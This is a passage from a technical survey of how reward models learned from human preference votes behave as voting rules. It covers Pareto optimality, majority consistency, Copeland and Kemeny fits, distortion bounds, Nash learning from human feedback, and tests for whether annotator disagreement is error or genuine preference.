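The two groups disagree on every pair of a, b and c, always by 60 to 40. Without the copies, the best free scores are equally spaced at 0.54, 0.27 and 0, and the weights (0.27, 0) produce exactly these scores. These weights ignore the second feature, so they put c′ below c because the first feature of c′ is slightly negative. To put c′ above c, the second weight would have to be more than half the first, which would upset the spacing needed to fit 12 of the 15 pairs. The one unanimous pair shifts the weights only to about (0.26, 0.02), because its two responses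 are too close together for it to outweigh those 12.

Ge and colleagues extend the argument to the other losses in their class by moving the copies closer to the originals. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the published proof uses an incorrect set of weights for the larger group. Making the second weight larger fixes the proof.

The reversal in this example is tiny, at 0.002, compared with a gap of 0.54 between a and c. It disappears if all the copies are ten times as far from their originals. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that large reversals are common.

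Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with an even smaller example, in which a single annotator rules out any disagreement. The annotator has weights (ε, 1), with ε between 0 and 1, and the responses are a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (−δ, δ) for a small δ. The fit must choose weights of length 1. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the annotator ranks a ≻ c ≻ b. The direction of the weights affects the loss mainly through the comparisons of a with b and a with c, because a is far from both. The best direction is therefore only about 3 degrees from the first axis. The fit ranks b above c, since c beats b only when that angle is more than 45 degrees.

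Because the weight vector has a fixed length, the fit favors the comparisons that reduce its loss most. If the weights could grow without limit, one annotator's ranking would be easy to reproduce. With several annotators, the weights need no explicit limit, because large score gaps on disputed pairs increase the loss and so keep the weights small.

### Using only the majority on each pair

Majority labels solve one of the two problems. Ge and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.6) that a linear fit to majority labels returns the majority ranking whenever some weights produce it, for any loss that never rises with the winner's lead and is lower somewhere than at a tie. The loss needn't be convex. Multiplying those weights by a large number brings the loss on every label as close as desired to its lowest value. Any other ranking gets at least one label wrong, and the loss on that label is at least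 as high as at a tie.

The proof relies on weights that can grow without limit, so its conclusion can fail when the weights are penalized. With the logistic loss and a very strong L2 penalty, the weights become proportional to the sum of winner-minus-loser feature vectors over all pairs. In the six-response example this sum is (16.01, 7.94), which again puts c′ just below c.

Pareto optimality is harder to restore. By Theorem 3.7, no linear rule that depends only on which response the majority prefers in each pair can guarantee it. The proof uses five annotators and nine responses with four features. Eight responses lie at plus and minus one on each axis, and the ninth, c*, lies at 0.2 on all four. A majority prefers c* to each of the others, but c* lies inside their convex hull, so any ranking that a linear reward can produce must place some other response above it.

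Ge and colleagues then construct several electorates with exactly the same majorities. In each one, all five annotators rank c* second, and at least one of the eight outer responses is nobody's first choice, so everyone prefers c* to that response. A rule that uses only majorities must give all these electorates the same ranking. Whichever response that ranking places above c*, everyone in one of the electorates prefers c* to it. Avoiding this mistake requires information about which majorities are unanimous.

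### Where this leaves robust losses

The sigmoid loss and the losses from gamma and density power divergence aren't convex, so Theorem 3.1 doesn't apply to them. At moderate settings they still resemble the logistic loss. In the six-response example, the fitted shares are all close to one half. In that range, the gamma loss with γ = 1 and the density power loss with β = 1 behave much like the logistic loss, and both also leave c′ below c.

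At the other extreme, fitting with a sharp enough sigmoid approaches the available ranking that contradicts the fewest votes, according to the theorem in *Differential Voting*. Ge and colleagues call this rule linear Kemeny. It satisfies pairwise majority consistency and, for whole rankings, reinforcement. But it violates Pareto optimality and can even deny first place to a response that everyone ranks first.

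Their example has six annotators, seven features and 20 responses, arranged so that the rankings depend on seven comparisons between weights:

θ₁ > θ₂, θ₂ > θ₃, …, θ₆ > θ₇, θ₇ > θ₁.

These seven conditions form a cycle, so no set of weights satisfies all of them. All six annotators agree on the first condition, which determines only whether response 1 ranks above response 2. Each of the other six conditions determines the order of three responses, and five of the six annotators agree on it.

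Breaking the first comparison contradicts six votes, all on one pair. The other six comparisons then hold, and each contradicts one annotator on three pairs, adding 18 votes for a total of 24. Breaking one of those six instead contradicts five annotators on three pairs, or 15 votes. The remaining five contradict three votes each, adding another 15 for a total of 30. Linear Kemeny therefore ranks response 2 above response 1, although all six annotators rank response 1 first.

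Trimmed likelihood does the same thing. By the same argument as before, enough trimming gives the Kemeny ranking among the rankings that linear rewards can produce. Six annotators judging 190 pairs cast 1,140 votes. If a developer discards between 24 and 29 of them, just over 2 per cent, only one of these rankings fits the rest perfectly, and it puts response 2 first. The discarded votes include all six for response 1 over response 2, so a method meant to remove errors would remove the annotators' unanimous judgement about the top of the ranking.

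With linear rewards, moderate score gaps can give a lower sigmoid loss than the best clear ranking. This could not happen with free scores, because the loss was an average over random rankings, all of which free scores could produce. With linear rewards, the average can include rankings that no weights produce, and some of these may contradict fewer votes. Suppose the ten annotators' responses lie on a line with b at 0, a at 0.1 and c at 1. The best available ranking, b ≻ a ≻ c, contradicts 1.1 votes per annotator, but the sigmoid loss falls to about 1.03 at a finite weight that separates a and b clearly from c while leaving them fairly close to each other. The loss reaches linear Kemeny only if the sigmoid also becomes sharper.

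### Leximax Copeland

Ge and colleagues' own rule satisfies both properties by giving up on minimising a loss. They call it leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, and it fills the ranking from the top:

1. Count how many others each response beats by majority, and list the pairs on which everyone agrees.
2. For the next open position, go through the unplaced responses from the highest Copeland score down.
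3. For each one, check whether any weights place it there while keeping the positions already filled and every unanimous preference.
4. Place the first response that passes, then return to step 2 until the ranking is complete.

The check in step 3 is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. It looks for weights that make the higher response in each required comparison score at least 1 more than the lower one. With m responses, the whole procedure solves on the order of m² such programs, so it avoids the NP-hard search of the Kemeny rule.

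The rule always finds a ranking under the model's assumptions, because each annotator's own ranking is available and respects every unanimous preference. It satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. If a majority of annotators rank a response first, the rule does too, and a winner stays the winner if some annotators move it up in their rankings. Like ordinary Copeland, the rule violates reinforcement.

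In the seven-response example, the compromise response has the highest Copeland score but fails the check for first place. The rule therefore puts the response with the next-highest score first and the compromise second, and the resulting ranking is identical to that of one of the three annotators. With the 20 responses, the rule keeps response 1 first and goes against the last comparison in the circle instead, which contradicts 30 votes rather than 24.

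The rule needs only the majorities and the unanimous pairs, which a developer could estimate from a sample. But one careless click can break a pair's unanimity and remove a constraint, and with many annotators few pairs will be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore consider Pareto optimality more relevant when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each applied to every pair. Violating it then means that a less helpful and more harmful response can get the higher reward.

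### More flexible models

Nonlinear reward models can still violate both properties. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and strictly convex losses such as the logistic. Two features and three annotators are enough to produce the violations. For degree k, their example uses k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

Two of the annotators care only about the first feature, x, and the third cares only about the second, y. Among most of the responses compared, a gain in x comes with a larger loss in y. The score −x − y exactly reproduces the scores that would fit best if each response could be scored freely, and the responses are spread out so that no other polynomial of that degree does. The fitted reward therefore falls as either feature rises, although no annotator wants less of either. When one response has a near-copy that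 is slightly better on both features, all three annotators prefer the copy, but the fit ranks it lower.

They extend the result on Pareto optimality to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, provided that the parameters stay within a certain bound. They conjecture that it also holds for deeper networks and for transformers of fixed size. This doesn't mean that a particular large network fails on a particular dataset. A model flexible enough to score all the training responses independently is back in the free-scores setting for those responses, but the examples show that a model with fixed flexibility can always be given a larger set of responses that it can't score independently.

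### Choosing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy get a positive result by changing the data instead. With a linear reward, only the difference between the two responses' feature vectors matters in a comparison. They consider an idealised dataset whose differences all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. A linear fit to this dataset satisfies Pareto optimality if at least two annotators have different directions and the loss is convex, bounded below, never increasing in the winner's lead, and smooth with a non-zero slope at a tie. This holds for every possible comparison, including those absent from the data.

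The proof relies on symmetry, which makes each annotator's loss on data like these depend only on the length of the fitted weights and their angle to the annotator's own weights. The loss falls as the angle shrinks. Suppose the fit went against a direction that all annotators like. Turning the fitted weights towards that direction, while keeping their length, can reduce their angle to every annotator's weights. That would lower everybody's loss, so the original weights were not the best fit.

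Equal lengths are essential. Hollender and Kraiczy show that two weighted annotators and evenly spread directions aren't enough if comparisons are longer along one axis than along the other. A developer can equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the six-response example, this moves the logistic fit from about (0.26, 0.02) to about (0.1, 1.0), and the new fit ranks all six responses as the majority does. The division also gives comparisons between near-identical responses as much influence as comparisons between very different ones, which could be a drawback if annotators choose between near-copies nearly at random. Evening out the directions is harder and may require new comparisons.

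Pairwise majority consistency still fails with perfectly uniform data if the loss is strictly convex. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a fault. When annotators fall into two camps with different weights, consistency requires the fit to adopt the larger camp's weights entirely, even if that camp has only 51 per cent of the votes, and to switch to the other camp's weights if two per cent change sides. A developer may prefer a compromise between the two sets of weights.

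### Testing whether a linear reward can comply

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and votes as given and ask whether any weights satisfy the required majorities. For each majority pair, their test subtracts the loser's features from the winner's and multiplies the difference by a non-negative number. It then adds up the results. Suitable weights exist exactly when the sum can be zero only if all the multipliers are zero. For the ten annotators with b at 0, a at 1 and c at 2, the difference is 1 for a's win over b and −1 for its win over c. Multiplying both by 1 gives a sum of zero, so no weight can satisfy both majorities.

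If the test fails, their method adds an individual correction to each response's score and finds the smallest total correction that satisfies the unanimous pairs and as many majorities as possible. When majorities form cycles, it drops some of them but never a unanimous one. Unlike leximax Copeland, it always returns an answer, even if the annotators' own rankings aren't linear. Only responses already compared have corrections, so a new response is scored by the linear part alone. A second version therefore also adds a penalty for majorities that the linear part gets wrong.

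They tested the linear parts on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements. In this data, groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 questions, with 2,000 statements and 768 features.

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majorities reversed | All pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
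| Smallest correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Smallest correction, with errors penalised | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference, so the 2.24 per cent must be due to shared features or incomplete optimisation. The small numbers in the other rows show that a model using the same features could have agreed with nearly all the majorities, although the Bradley–Terry fit didn't. But the methods were fitted to these same comparisons, so the results don't show which method would do better on new statements.

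### What the model can tell apart

The features also determine which responses the model can distinguish. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) split a reward model's excess loss over perfect prediction of every vote share into two parts. Embedding loss arises when responses with different vote shares have the same features. Agreement cost arises when no set of scores can reproduce the vote shares that the features can still distinguish.

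In one example, two thirds of annotators prefer the first response to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first. If the features merge the first and third responses, their average share against the second is one half, which hides the cycle, and all the excess is embedding loss. If the features separate all three, the cycle is visible and all the excess is agreement cost. In both cases the best scores for the three responses are equal, so the excess is 0.057 on each pair either way.

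Dong and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons. As they added features, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. They conclude that richer features can hurt. But adding a feature can't raise the lowest achievable total on the same data, because the model can always be fitted without using it. The intermediate minimum probably reflects imperfect fitting or the limits they place on score gaps, rather than harm from the added features themselves.

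Merging responses does change which response wins. If each group of responses the model can't tell apart has its own free score, and all pairs are sampled equally, the fitted equations add up within each group, so the fit ranks groups by the average Borda count of their members. The ten annotators' Borda counts are 1.7 for a, 1.8 for b and 1.0 for c, counting each response's tie with itself. A model that can't tell b from c ranks both by their average, 1.4, and puts a first. Adding a feature that separates b from c makes b the winner, although six of the ten annotators still prefer a to both.

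## What downweighting dissent does to welfare and minorities

A vote records which response an annotator prefers but not how much the choice matters to them, so votes alone can't show which voting rule does people the most good. A common measure of that good is average utility, the average of how much each person values a response. For the same votes, moving a fit from Borda count towards Copeland or Kemeny can raise or lower average utility, depending on how strongly people hold their preferences.

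### The same votes with different stakes

The ten annotators' vote shares come from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which also gives each annotator's utilities. Six annotators value a at 10, b at 3 and c at 2. Three value a at 0, b at 3 and c at 2, and the last values a at 0, b at 1 and c at 2. The averages are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. Switching from Borda, which picks b, to Copeland or Kemeny, which pick a, therefore more than doubles average utility.

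If the rankings stay the same and each annotator values their favourite response at 10, the middle one at v and their last choice at 0, the average utility is 6 for a, 3 + 0.7v for b and 1 + 0.3v for c.

| Value v of the middle response | Average for a | Average for b | Average for c | Effect of moving from b to a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3.7 | 1.3 | Raises average utility |
| 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 2.5 | Lowers it slightly |
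| 9 | 6 | 9.3 | 3.7 | Lowers it by a third |

Changing the rule raises average welfare if v is below about 4.3 and lowers it if v is above that. In every row, three of the four dissenters drop from 10 to 0 and the fourth drops from v to 0, while each of the six people in the majority gains 10 − v. At v = 1 the majority gains 54 in total and the dissenters lose 31, but at v = 9 the majority gains only 6 and the dissenters lose 39.

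Average utility does not depend on how utility is distributed among annotators. Halpern and colleagues contrast it with Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities, which favours responses with broad approval. Under the utilities in the original proof, response a has by far the higher average, but four annotators get zero utility from it, so its Nash welfare is zero, while b's is positive. A more egalitarian standard can therefore favour Borda's choice even where majoritarian fitting raises average utility.

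No learning method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.4, using two responses. Everyone values the first at 0. In one population, half the people value the second at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, the values are 1 and −3, for an average of −1. Both populations split their votes evenly, so any method must give the same answer for both. Asking each annotator for more can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per annotator, or a choice among three responses, reveal how preferences are distributed, but only under assumptions about the structure of those preferences.

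### How much intensity Borda count captures

Borda count does reflect strength of preference to some extent. For a person z, let F_z(x) be the fraction of responses that z values below x, with those valued at exactly x counting half. Proposition 3.5 of Siththaranjan and colleagues states that

Borda count of a = average over people z of F_z(u(a, z)),

where u(a, z) is the utility of a to z. Average utility is the same expression without F_z. The identity holds because F_z(u(a, z)) is the fraction of responses over which z would choose a, counting a's tie with itself as half a win. Averaging that over people gives a's average pairwise share.

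With three responses, an annotator contributes 5/6 to their first choice, 1/2 to their second and 1/6 to their third, whatever their utilities are. Over the ten annotators, these contributions average to the Borda counts given earlier, 0.57 for a and 0.60 for b. Borda thus measures how strongly an annotator prefers one response to another by how many responses they rank between the two. If everyone's utilities are evenly spaced between the same top and bottom values, as in the row with v = 5, Borda ranks responses exactly by average utility.

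Real utilities may be spaced quite differently. If each person's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, F_z is S-shaped, and Borda gives too little weight to very strong likes and dislikes. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this disadvantages people with a lot at stake but also keeps a small group with extreme preferences from dictating the result.

Copeland and Kemeny capture less, because when the majorities form a ranking, both rules return that ranking no matter how many other responses the minority on a pair would place between the two responses in it.

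### When the choice of rule doesn't matter

Under some conditions all three rules rank by average utility. Each person's utility for a response is the average for that response plus a personal deviation. Theorem 3.2 of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows that the standard fit ranks responses by average utility if the deviations are independent across responses and all follow the same distribution, and if the difference between two deviations has a median of zero and can be arbitrarily small.

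The proof also shows that a majority prefers a response with a higher average to any response with a lower one. Majority votes therefore rank the responses in the same order as the averages, and so do Copeland and Kemeny. In this case, downweighting dissent does not change the ranking.

These conditions suit annotators who all misjudge quality to the same degree, but work much less well for annotators whose interests conflict, because people often disagree far more about some responses than others. For example, among the ten annotators, response a is worth 10 to some and 0 to others, while response c is worth 2 to everyone.

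### The Pell Grant example

The college-admissions assistant described earlier also violates the conditions, because the Pell Grant matters little to its high-income users and a great deal to its low-income ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest 80 per cent as a possible share of high-income users. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers each high-income user's utility by 1 unit and raises each low-income user's by 20. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but loses the vote by 80 to 20.

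With only two responses, Borda count is majority rule, so the standard fit already ranks the grant response second, by a margin of log 4, or about 1.39. Robust fitting therefore doesn't create this problem.

Downweighting dissent can, however, stop a minority's favourite from winning when the standard fit would put it first. Suppose there are six responses. The high-income users, who make up 80 per cent of the total, rank ordinary advice first and the grant response second. The low-income users rank the grant response first and the ordinary advice last. The grant response averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.2 Borda points per user, and the ordinary advice averages 0.8 × 5 = 4.0, so the standard fit puts the grant response first. But the ordinary advice wins under Copeland and Kemeny, because 80 per cent of users rank it first, and it also wins under any fit that comes close enough to either rule.

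The four extra responses let the low-income users show how far apart the two options are for them, but only crudely. The rankings could look exactly the same if the extra responses were just worse copies of the grant response and these users hardly cared which option they got.

### Distortion, the worst-case loss

Votes don't determine average utility, so theorists study how far a method's choice can fall short of the best response. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, adapt a measure from voting theory called distortion, which is the largest possible ratio of the best response's average utility to that of the response the method picks. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose up to half of the achievable average utility.

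In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person chooses a over b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))), where η sets how sharply choices follow utility. Each person has their own Bradley–Terry model, so people can disagree with each other and individuals can choose inconsistently. This inconsistency is useful because people who barely care vote almost at random, so their votes largely cancel out.

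They don't cancel out completely. Take η = 4.6, at which a person picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1 per cent of the time. Suppose that 2.3 per cent of people value a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The small group picks a in 99 per cent of its votes, and everyone else votes against it 51 per cent of the time. Every pairwise share is then one half, so the shares don't distinguish a from the other responses. But a's average utility is 0.023 and that of every other response is 0.0098, a ratio of 2.34.

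Gölz and colleagues use populations like this one to prove that, if each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. If people make several comparisons each, the same limit holds for every rule that gives a Condorcet loser no more than its equal share of the probability of winning.

They showed that the distortion of Borda, and so of the standard fit, is at least about η when η is large and at most D², which grows like η². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered the upper limit to 2D, or about η, which nearly matches the lower limit. They also proved that Copeland has the same upper limit and a worst case close to η.

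| Rule | Distortion is at most | Worst case is at least, for large η |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries (explained below) | D, about η/2 | about η/2 |
| Borda | 2D, about η | about η |
| Copeland | 2D, about η | about η |
| Kemeny (derived below) | 2D, about η | about 5η/8 |

Alipour and Goyal's argument for Borda extends to Kemeny, although their summary of results doesn't include that rule. Let w be the response that Kemeny ranks first and x the response with the highest average utility.

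1. If w beats x by majority, the ratio of their average utilities is at most D, by a result that holds for any two responses.
2. If x beats w, consider the responses that Kemeny ranks between them. Moving w to just below x can't reduce the number of contradicted votes, so w's margins against those responses and x add up to at least zero. The margin against x is negative, so the margins against the responses in between have a positive sum.
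3. Moving x to just above w can't reduce the number either. By the same reasoning, x's margins against the responses in between have a negative sum.
4. So w's average share against those responses is above one half, and x's is below. The proof for Borda needs only these two facts, about all the other responses rather than those in between, and the limit of 2D follows.

The lower figure for Kemeny comes from a theorem by Alipour and Goyal that any deterministic rule based on rounded margins has a distortion of at least about 5η/8. Kemeny uses exact margins, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but a small change to the proof's example extends the bound to Kemeny. In that example, three responses beat each other in a cycle by equal margins, and one has a much lower average utility than the others. If the best response's majority over the worst is slightly smaller than the other two majorities,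 Kemeny's ranking contradicts it and puts the worst response first.

These worst cases for Copeland and Kemeny involve cycles. If there is a Condorcet winner, both rules choose it, and since it beats the best response directly, the loss is at most D. Borda doesn't always choose the Condorcet winner, so this argument doesn't improve its guarantee. This favours majoritarian fitting, but only in the worst case. For the ten annotators with v = 9, Borda's choice is still much better on average.

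The guarantees also depend on noise in people's choices. As η grows, choices reveal less about strength of preference. Gölz and colleagues point out that with perfectly consistent voters, Borda and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion. Removing the inconsistency from a person's answers can therefore do harm. If annotators judged the same pair several times and a developer kept only each person's most frequent answer, weak preferences would look more like strong ones.

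A large ratio doesn't always mean a large loss. In the example with η = 4.6, the best response is only 0.013 better than the others on a scale from 0 to 1. Alipour and Goyal consider this a weakness of the framework, because voters in the model respond to differences in utility while distortion measures a ratio.

Copeland looks better in a different model, in which people and responses are points in a space and a person's dissatisfaction with a response is the distance between them. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) reports that Copeland's distortion in this model is 5 and that no deterministic rule using rankings can do better than 3. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) shows that Copeland's distortion falls to at most 2 under one model of noisy votes. But distances restrict how people can disagree. If one person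 is close to two responses, anyone else who is close to one of them can't be far from the other. That would rule out a version of the Pell Grant example in which both groups like the grant response but only one group likes the ordinary advice.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Maximal lotteries reach the best possible guarantee, D, by using randomness. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses such that, if one response is drawn from it and another from any rival distribution, the expected margin never favours the rival. It is the optimal strategy in a game where two players each pick a response and the payoff is the margin between them. Alipour and Goyal show that for large η no deterministic rule based on rounded margins can match this guarantee, but whether some other deterministic rule could is open.

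A maximal lottery gives a Condorcet winner probability 1, so for the ten annotators it always returns a. When three responses form a cycle, the lottery gives each one a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the population that Procaccia and colleagues used to study copies, a beats b by 0.28, b beats c by 0.28 and c beats a by 0.10, so the probabilities are 0.42 for a, 0.15 for b and 0.42 for c.

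Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the same idea to a language model. It trains the model without scores until no permitted alternative would produce responses that people prefer on average. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers usually do this through self-play, in which the model competes against versions of itself.

Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF keeps the guarantee of D even when the tuned model must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the base model. Under the same constraint, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially in η. In their example, most comparisons involve a response c that the base model almost never produces. Tuning can then only shift probability between a and b, but their scores depend mainly on how they do against c. A tiny minority that loves b can give it the higher score, although a has a far higher average utility. If the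 developer's choices of the two responses in a pair are correlated, RLHF's distortion has no limit, even for a fixed η. Alipour and Goyal leave open how other rules perform under such constraints.

NLHF doesn't protect minorities as such. In the two-response version of the Pell Grant example, without a KL constraint, it would give every user the ordinary advice. The opposite approach is to return a randomly chosen annotator's favourite, so that each group gets its share of responses. Alipour and Goyal show that this can lose a lot of welfare, with a distortion that grows in proportion to the number of responses. If everyone has a different favourite but the same close second choice, the method almost never returns the response that would please them all.

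### When score gaps stop measuring disagreement

Robust fitting can affect minorities even when it doesn't change the winner. Suppose there are only two responses and the base model produces them equally often. The standard fit sets the gap between their scores to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the majority's share. If β, the strength of tuning, is 1, the tuned model then produces the majority's choice with probability exactly p, so a minority of 40 per cent gets its preferred response 40 per cent of the time.

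Other fits change this probability. The following values come from applying each method's definition to one pair.

| Fit | Majority of 60% | Majority of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Standard, density power or gamma | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Flip correction, ε = 0.1 | 0.63 | Approaches 1 |
| Trimming a tenth of the votes | 0.67 | Approaches 1 |
| Majority label from five raters, over many draws | 0.68 | 0.99 |
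| Sigmoid loss with an L2 penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Sigmoid loss or population majority label, no penalty | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 |

With only two responses, density power and gamma divergence don't change the probability, because their fits reproduce the vote share exactly. Without a penalty, the sigmoid loss keeps widening the score gap as long as training continues, and so does trimming once it has removed the whole minority. This happens whether the majority is 51 per cent or 99 per cent, so the gap depends on how long training runs and how strong any penalty is, and no longer measures how divided people are.

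A developer could compensate by reducing β, but one value of β normally applies to all prompts. If the fit gives a narrow majority and a near-unanimous one the same gap, the model will favour both equally strongly at any β. Strong tuning also concentrates the model's responses even with the standard fit. At β = 5, an answer preferred by 60 per cent of annotators makes up 88 per cent of responses.

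For the ten annotators and the earlier base model, a model tuned on the standard scores at β = 1 produces b 38 per cent of the time. Tuning on the scores from majority labels with λ = 0.1 cuts that to 9 per cent and raises a from 54 to 90 per cent, although four of the ten annotators prefer b to a.

In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe this kind of concentration in practice as preference collapse. As optimisation gets stronger, tuned models can settle on a few high-scoring responses, even if the scores would support a wider range. The research they summarise links this to amplified majority views and less varied output. This supports the claim that optimisation narrows behaviour, but the survey doesn't compare standard losses with robust ones, so the claim that saturating and trimmed fits make the problem worse rests on the calculations above.

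### Different responses for different groups

Every method so far gives all users the same distribution of responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) drops that restriction. Its algorithm, GLHF, learns one model whose responses depend on which groups a user belongs to. With enough data, it achieves the distortion limit D for every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the model is free to choose it, that group's distortion approaches 1.

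A test of GLHF used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and held-out ratings to measure welfare. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with NLHF.

In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant only to low-income users would raise average utility by 4 units, compared with 3.2 for mentioning it to everyone. But this requires data on who belongs to which group, both in training and in use. The guarantee also covers only the groups on the list, so if low-income users aren't on it, the model could still leave out the grant, as the majority prefers.

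## Testing whether dissent is error or a different preference

Six of the ten annotators prefer a to b. The same 60–40 split would appear if every annotator preferred a but chose wrongly 40 per cent of the time. A developer can't distinguish these cases using anonymous single labels, however many they collect, because each new label favours a with probability 0.6 in both cases.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out what anonymous forced choices leave undetermined. Let m be the probability that a particular annotator chooses a minus the probability that the same annotator chooses b. The average of m over annotators is μ, which equals the margin M_ab. Its variance, τ, measures persistent disagreement between annotators. The probability that an annotator would decline to choose if the form allowed it is α. Anonymous forced choices determine μ, but they are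 consistent with any α up to 1 − |μ| and, for a given α, any τ up to 1 − α − μ². For a 60–40 split, α can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and if α is 0, τ can be anything from 0 to 0.96. Robust losses use the same labels, so they can't determine α or τ either.

### Asking the same person again

Repeated questions separate the two readings. The table gives four populations that all produce a 60–40 split.

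| Population | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers a and errs 40% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose a, 40% always choose b | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 62.5% prefer a, 37.5% prefer b, and everyone errs 10% of the time | 48% | 18% | 0% |
| 20% always choose a, and 80% have no preference and guess | 48% | 40% | 80% |

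Saravanan and colleagues prove that the first rate minus the second is τ/2. If everyone has a fixed preference and errs at the same rate ε, the second rate is 2ε(1 − ε), so a developer can also solve for ε. In the third row, this gives ε = 0.1 and means that a share of 0.625 of annotators truly prefer a. The last row resembles the first unless annotators can decline to choose, so a full diagnosis needs both repeated questions and a "no preference" option.

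Testing a single comparison requires many labels. Saravanan and colleagues propose treating dissent as noise when τ and α are both low, personalising when only τ is high, and asking further questions when α is high. If the true values are at least 0.2 from the thresholds, guaranteeing the correct choice with 95 per cent probability requires about 3,800 repeated pairs of labels, 15,300 single labels and 240 labels with the option to decline. These are worst-case figures, and in their simulations 512 single labels and at most 64 of each other kind were enough. A developer can also average the gap between the two disagreement rates over many comparisons, which gives the average τ but does not determine how to treat dissent in any one comparison.

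The method assumes that an annotator's two answers to the same question are related only through the annotator's preference. Annotators who remember their first answer will repeat it even if it was an error, so the second question should come much later and show the responses in the opposite order. An annotator can also make the same mistake both times for other reasons, such as a false belief about the facts.

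An unstable answer isn't always a mistake either, since people who barely prefer one response may choose it only slightly more than half the time. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) uses this variation to recover average utility. It assumes that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with a known relation between utility and choice, so that the frequency of each answer measures strength of preference. The number of repeats needed per person and task then grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility to be detected. Existing data lack these repeats. The public chatbot comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in January 2024, fewer than three each, and those votes weren't repeats of the same comparison.

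### Other questions that help

Another test is to have annotators pick the best of three responses. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two populations. In the first, all six rankings of a, b and c are equally common. In the second, half the voters hold a ≻ b ≻ c and half hold c ≻ b ≻ a. Every pairwise share is one half in both populations, but each response is the favourite of a third of the voters in the first, while b is nobody's favourite in the second. If people shared one set of scores and differed only through the Gumbel noise behind the Bradley–Terry model, the pairwise shares would determine the three-way shares. A clear departure from that prediction is evidence against this model of error, though other kinds of error could also cause it.

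Asking annotators for their reasons can reveal problems that repeating the question can't. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each would answer consistently, so a consistency check would show stable preferences when the real problem is the instructions. A developer can discover this by interviewing annotators or recording the criterion behind every label, then clarify the instructions and ask again. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as disagreement that people can generally resolve by correcting mistakes or clarifying the task, and signal as disagreement that comes from annotators' own beliefs and experience.

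### Disagreement in real preference data

Few public datasets keep individual labels, and fewer record the same person answering the same question twice. The table includes both disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person, which aren't directly comparable.

| Dataset | How the labels arose | What counts as disagreement | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Four annotators compared each pair | Opposite preferences, not all of them slight | 39% of pairs |
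| HelpSteer2 | Three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 | Opposite preferences, not all of them slight | 24% of pairs |
| PRISM | The same annotator rated near-identical exchanges | Ratings at least 15 points apart out of 100 | 20% of 683 cases |
| PluriHarms | The same annotator rated the harm of equivalent prompts | Ratings more than 15 points apart out of 100 | 29% of 281 cases |

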